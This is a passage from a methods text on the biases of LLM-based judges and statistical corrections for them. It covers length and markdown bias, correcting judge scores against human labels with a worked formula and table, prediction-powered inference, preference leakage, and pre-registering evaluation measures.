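Researchers can limit the effect of length by comparing only answers of similar length. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* kept only pairs with a length ratio of no more than 2.0 when measuring other biases. Researchers can also correct for length statistically, which removed most of the apparent gain from sentence-level rewards. But if an annotator complained that an answer "lacks depth", the extra length may be the repair, and correcting for it would remove part of the real gain. Researchers should therefore report scores both with and without the correction. If formatting is not itself the target, they can remove the effect of markdown by converting all answers to plain text before judging.

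Giving the judge better instructions helps less reliably. Asking Claude Sonnet 4 to reason step by step reduced its formatting bias from 0.68 to 0.49. Soumik combined this with a scoring guide and showed Claude the answers in both orders, which raised its agreement with people from 58.0% to 69.5%. But its formatting bias with the combined method was 0.73, so a judge can agree with people more often and still have a bias that matters for a particular comparison.

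Using several judges from unrelated model families reduces the effect of any one family's preferences, but it doesn't remove preferences that all the judges share. All five of Soumik's judges favoured markdown to some degree, so a majority vote among them would probably favour it too.

### Correcting a judge against human labels

If people check a sample of the answers, researchers can estimate the judge's errors and correct for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this formula:

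$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose the judge decides whether an answer is free of invented sources. Then $\hat p$ is the share of answers it passes, $q_1$ the probability that it passes a clean answer, $q_0$ the probability that it catches a faulty one, and $\hat\theta$ the estimated true share of clean answers. In this hypothetical example, two models are equally good, but the span model's polished style makes its faults harder for the judge to catch.

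| | A/B model | Span model |
|---|---|---|
| True share of clean answers | 60% | 60% |
| Clean answers that the judge passes ($q_1$) | 90% | 90% |
| Faulty answers that the judge catches ($q_0$) | 70% | 50% |
| Share that the judge passes ($\hat p$) | 66% | 74% |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 60% | 60% |
| Corrected with average error rates | 52% | 68% |

The 8-point gain in the raw scores is false. For the span model, the correct calculation is $(0.74 + 0.5 - 1)/(0.5 + 0.9 - 1) = 0.6$. But if the researchers pool the human labels from both models, $q_0$ averages 0.6 and the false gain doubles to 16 points. Researchers comparing training methods therefore need separate human labels for each model.

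Correcting for a poor judge also requires many human-checked answers. By this formula, estimating the span model's rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 1,400 of them, split evenly between clean and faulty answers, even with unlimited machine judgements. Without the judge, people would need to check only about 370 answers. If the judge were right 95% of the time on both clean and faulty answers, fewer than 100 human-checked answers would be enough.

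*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes a simpler method, prediction-powered inference, which subtracts the judge's average error on the human-checked sample from its overall score. For the span model, this lowers the score by 14 points, from 74% to 60%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports simulations by the developers of a statistics package, in which tests on uncorrected scores gave false positives, while corrected tests kept them at the intended rate. The package requires at least 15 human labels, because with very few labels the corrected estimate can be worse than one based on the human labels alone.

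Correcting a judge's average error doesn't make its scores informative. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which compared judges with workers' ratings, calibration almost eliminated the average error. But a constant that didn't use the judges' scores matched the overall acceptance rate about as well, and adding those scores to a small human sample did not consistently make the estimates more precise.

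Li and colleagues also tried to reduce preference leakage by calibrating the judge's scores on a separate held-out set. They measured how much more often a judge wrongly favoured its student than it wrongly favoured the other model. Calibration cut this difference from 17.8 to 7.3 points, whereas with prompting it was 18.3. They call these results preliminary, and 7.3 points could still decide a close comparison.

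### Registering the measures in advance

Before training, researchers can publish a plan that names the target measure, the prompts in each scope group, the side effects they will test and how large a change they will accept. For this comparison, the plan should also specify the judge, its instructions, the length correction and the rule for choosing a checkpoint. Readers could then check whether the researchers changed the scope groups after seeing the results.

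Choosing the measures in advance doesn't remove a judge's bias, and researchers can't predict every side effect. They should also look for unexpected changes, report them separately from the planned measures, and test for them again on new prompts.
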